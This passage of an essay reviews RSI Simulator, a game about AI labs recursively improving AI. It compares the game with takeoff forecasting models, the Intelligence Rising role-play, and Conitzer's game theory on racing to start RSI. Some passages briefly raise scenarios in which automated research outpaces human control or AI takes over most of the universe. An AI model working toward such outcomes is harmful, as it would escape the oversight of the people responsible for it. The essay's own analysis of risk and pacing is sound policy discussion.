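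The best spending plan also depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between researchers and chips. Suppose the best plan at current prices is to split the budget equally between researchers and chips for experiments, and then chips become four times cheaper. In the CES formula with equal weights, the best share for chips falls to 33 percent if σ is 0.5, stays at 50 percent if it is 1, and rises to 80 percent if it is 2. So σ determines even whether the player should put a larger or smaller share into chips, and Whitfill and Wu's estimates of it range from about zero to 2.58. A player who learned to put 80 percent into chips and did the same where σ is 0.5 would get less than half the research that the best split would produce.

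Paradigm's lesson that "weak links dominate" also depends on σ, since a scarce input matters much less when others can replace it. But at any σ, doubling one input alone less than doubles the research.

The lesson about how a loop can stall is more robust, because a single elasticity of zero is enough to stop the loop in any setting. A player who sees progress stop after a promising start and looks for the input or algorithm responsible has learned something that carries over to other settings.

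A player can use the explorer to correct some false impressions. But it covers only the economists' models, so the player can't use it to check whether a winning plan in the game would still win with different numbers.

### Winning and understanding

Paradigm's *Puzzles*, the page that hosts the challenges, invites players to submit a strategy, "see how it ranks, and iterate". This format suits trial and error. A player could hire researchers first in one run, buy chips first in the next, and keep whichever plan reached AGI sooner without knowing why it worked. A poor score wouldn't prove much either, since someone can understand diminishing returns and still license data at the wrong moment.

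No study seems to have examined what people learn from RSI Simulator. A useful one would test players on something other than their scores, since higher scores might only show that they had learned the game. For instance, researchers could describe two unfamiliar laboratories that have stopped hiring and buying chips, and ask players which will keep accelerating. Comparing the players with people who spent the same time using the explorer or reading would show whether the game added anything.

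Evidence from similar games is thin. *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2025) cites earlier work suggesting that games suit learning by doing, and mentions applications such as cybersecurity training. The team's own game about AI had been running for years, but their evaluations of its participants were still unpublished. It is plausible that a game improves people's judgment about AI, but the support for this is largely the impressions of those who make and run such games.

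Clark is more confident. His August 2026 newsletter contains what seems to be the only substantial response to RSI Simulator so far. He calls the game "Cookie Clicker, but for the singularity", after a browser game in which players spend cookies on things that bake more cookies. He thinks that better intuitions about RSI are of existential importance, and that games like this one make it easier to reason about the technology and the laboratories building it. Clark co-founded Anthropic and co-wrote its essay on RSI, so he is well placed to say whether the game's trade-offs resemble a laboratory's, but he also has a professional interest in the subject. His two-paragraph review gives no example of an intuition that he or anyone else gained by playing.

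### Models built for forecasting

Tom Davidson, then at the funder Open Philanthropy, built an earlier interactive model that, unlike the game, is meant to make predictions. It covers AI takeoff, the period in which AI goes from useful to better than people at nearly everything. According to a 2023 summary on the blog Astral Codex Ten, he forecast that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them, and would become significantly superhuman within another year.

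Epoch AI coded the model and put it on a website. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a "playground" where the user enters parameters and gets graphs and tables of the results. The site also reports a Monte Carlo analysis, which runs the model on 10,000 random samples of plausible parameter values and summarizes the outcomes. A second version changes the assumption about how much computation is needed to automate all productive tasks, and a further report estimates which parameters matter most.

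If the total elasticity of the laboratory in the first table is anywhere from 0.8 to 1.2, a thousandfold gain takes between 7.5 and 30 years. A single run of a game gives one date, while a Monte Carlo analysis shows the whole range and how often each part of it comes up.

| Tool | What the user changes | Who sets the parameters | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSI Simulator | Spending on labor, compute and data | Paradigm, for teaching | How early the player reached AGI |
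| Paradigm's explorer | Parameters of the economists' models | The user | How progress depends on the parameters |
| Davidson's takeoff model | Parameters of one large model | Davidson, from what he thinks plausible, or the user | Graphs, tables and a range of forecasts |

A forecasting model also has the advantage that anyone can compare its predictions with events and adjust it if they turn out to be wrong. Epoch AI has already rejected the default 2027 growth forecast from its own model, GATE, as too high. Paradigm makes no prediction, so the pace of progress in real laboratories would not show whether its game had taught people well.

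None of these tools can test its own equations. Davidson's framework, for example, assumes that capabilities increase continuously with training compute, and a user makes that assumption whichever parameter values they try. If a model multiplies algorithms by compute, no setting of its parameters will show that some algorithms help only in large training runs. Gundlach and colleagues had to train AI models to find that out. A player needs evidence of this kind, from outside the game, to judge whether to believe it.

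### Reaching AGI as early as possible

The challenge's goal of reaching AGI "as early as possible" is a good scoring rule because it forces players to think about what is holding the laboratory back, but it is much more doubtful as advice to a real laboratory.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a July 2026 statement by 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies, warned that automated research could accelerate AI beyond people's ability to understand or control it. These employees would therefore sometimes consider an earlier date worse, and they asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing progress.

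It is unclear from Paradigm's descriptions whether an accident or a rival can affect a run. If an accident could delay AGI, some caution would improve the score, but only to the extent that it saved time overall. Harm after AGI could not affect the score, which depends on when AGI arrives. Players might therefore come to see safety work as a delay to keep as short as possible, though nobody has checked whether they do.

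When a player has rivals, the best plan also depends on what they do. UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model in which adding firms to a race makes development faster and harmful outcomes more likely. Each firm may prefer a slower, safer race but find it hard to slow down alone. Firms can sometimes gain by credibly committing to safer development. Paradigm's multiplayer game, Pace, would be the natural place to learn this, but in its one-sentence description of the game, Paradigm does not say whether players can make such commitments or what counts as winning.

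### Four teams and a facilitator

Much more is known about Intelligence Rising, the game that Gruetzemacher and colleagues study. It grew out of role-play exercises in Oxford and Cambridge in 2017. Players usually form four teams, two governments and two technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses up to two policy actions, described in its own words, and divides its research effort among kinds of AI, without knowing what the others have chosen. A human facilitator then resolves all the choices together, taking into account each team's budget and its military, diplomatic and cyber power. Each team has its own conditions for victory, but everybody loses under some conditions, so being first is not always enough.

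Gruetzemacher and colleagues drew their conclusions from 43 games held between September 2020 and July 2024. Companies generally raced each other, emphasizing safety to governments but often giving it low priority internally. Governments that thought they were falling behind sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its most advanced AI. Several teams often developed AI that advanced at about the same time, so there was no single winner.

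These results are weak evidence about how a real race would go. The designers built the game so that companies race ahead unless governments act early, and then observed that governments struggle to keep up. The findings come from the recollections of three facilitators who helped design the game and co-wrote the paper. They also ruled on players' actions, including how safe an advanced AI system turned out to be, and filled in a record form for only 17 of the 43 games. Gruetzemacher and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems.

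At least 39 of the games included some participants who worked on AI development or governance, or were training to. Their background makes their decisions more realistic, but their experience is weak evidence of what a newcomer would learn.

RSI Simulator has no facilitator to steer the story, but its equations and parameters still reflect its designers' opinions. It also demands much less of its players than Intelligence Rising. Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* reports that a session of Intelligence Rising takes four to five hours, or about three in an abbreviated version, and that attempts to shorten it further failed. Gruetzemacher told Axios that people who play online tend to lose interest or answer emails. That is a discouraging sign for RSI Simulator, which is played in a browser and whose players averaged fewer than three runs each.

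### Whether to start when a rival might

Players of Intelligence Rising experience the pressure to race firsthand. In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, Conitzer (2026) uses game theory to work out when that pressure should exist. He imagines two players, which could be companies or countries, who each decide whether to start RSI. A player who starts gains a benefit of 1, and the other gains nothing from it. Starting also causes both players expected damage r, measured relative to that benefit.

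The table gives one player's result in each case. In the first three rows the risks add up, so two projects do twice the damage of one.

| Damage, r | Both start | Only this player starts | Only the rival starts | Neither starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0.75 | −0.5 | 0.25 | −0.75 | 0 |
| 1.5 | −2 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| 1.5, if a second project adds no risk | −0.5 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |

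When r is 0.25, each player does better by starting whatever the rival does, and both are happy with the result. When r is 0.75, each still does better by starting, but both end up worse off than if neither had. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma, the usual description of an AI race. When r is 1.5, each player does worse by starting, whatever the rival does.

The last row assumes that RSI either ends in disaster whoever starts it or is safe for everyone, so a second project makes no difference to the risk. A player whose rival has started does better by starting too, losing 0.5 instead of 1.5. But if the rival holds back, holding back is best. Game theorists call this a Stag Hunt, a game with two stable outcomes in which the players need to coordinate on the better one.

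Conitzer thinks the truth probably lies between these extremes. He doesn't calculate an intermediate case, but it is easy to do. Suppose a second project adds half as much damage as the first:

- If r is below 2/3, both players gain when both start.
- From 2/3 to 1, they face a Prisoner's Dilemma.
- From 1 to 2, they face a Stag Hunt.
- Above 2, starting never pays.

People who favor going ahead often argue that a rival will do it anyway. In this example, if r is between 1 and 2, that argument works only if the rival really will go ahead. An agreement to wait needs penalties in a Prisoner's Dilemma, because each side gains by breaking it. In a Stag Hunt, each side wants to keep the agreement as long as the other does, so a reliable way to check on the other side might be enough.

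Conitzer compares the Stag Hunt to two neighbors in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one lights candles, the other loses nothing more by doing the same. He finds it strange that they would ever get into this position, and suggests they did so out of habit. They always lit small candles safely, and now only large ones are for sale. AI developers are similarly used to everyone pushing ahead.

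His players choose only once, whereas a real company could stop, watch its rivals, and start again if they carried on. Irving (2026) defends pauses of this kind in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, with the company moving its staff to alignment research and products in the meantime. In the Stag Hunt, being able to resume makes it less risky to hold back first, because a company that misjudged its rival would lose some time rather than the whole benefit. Irving concedes that such a pause is in one way harder to agree to than a simple one, because the company would have to use ambiguous evidence about its rivals to decide whether to resume, and companies tend not to act on such evidence.

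The hardest number to supply is r. In October 2026, at an event held by the AI safety nonprofit FAR.AI, Conitzer joined a working group that tried to list the conditions under which starting RSI would make sense. Suggestions ranged from fixing cyber vulnerabilities to ensuring that AI would not take over most of the universe with space probes. Conitzer thinks the participants disagreed so widely because they were imagining different outcomes. Some imagined a much stronger version of today's AI, confined mostly to computers. Others imagined AI that runs factories and robots but still reasons in ways people can follow, or AI whose thinking people cannot understand.

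The basic economic models behind RSI Simulator treat capability as a single number, so the same curve could describe any of these three outcomes. They can still help with part of the problem. If the feedback is too weak, RSI may fizzle out and produce only somewhat better AI, with less benefit and less danger. Strong feedback may leave people little time to notice and correct a mistake. But even a player who knows exactly what makes progress accelerate would need to know what the resulting AI would do before putting a value on r.
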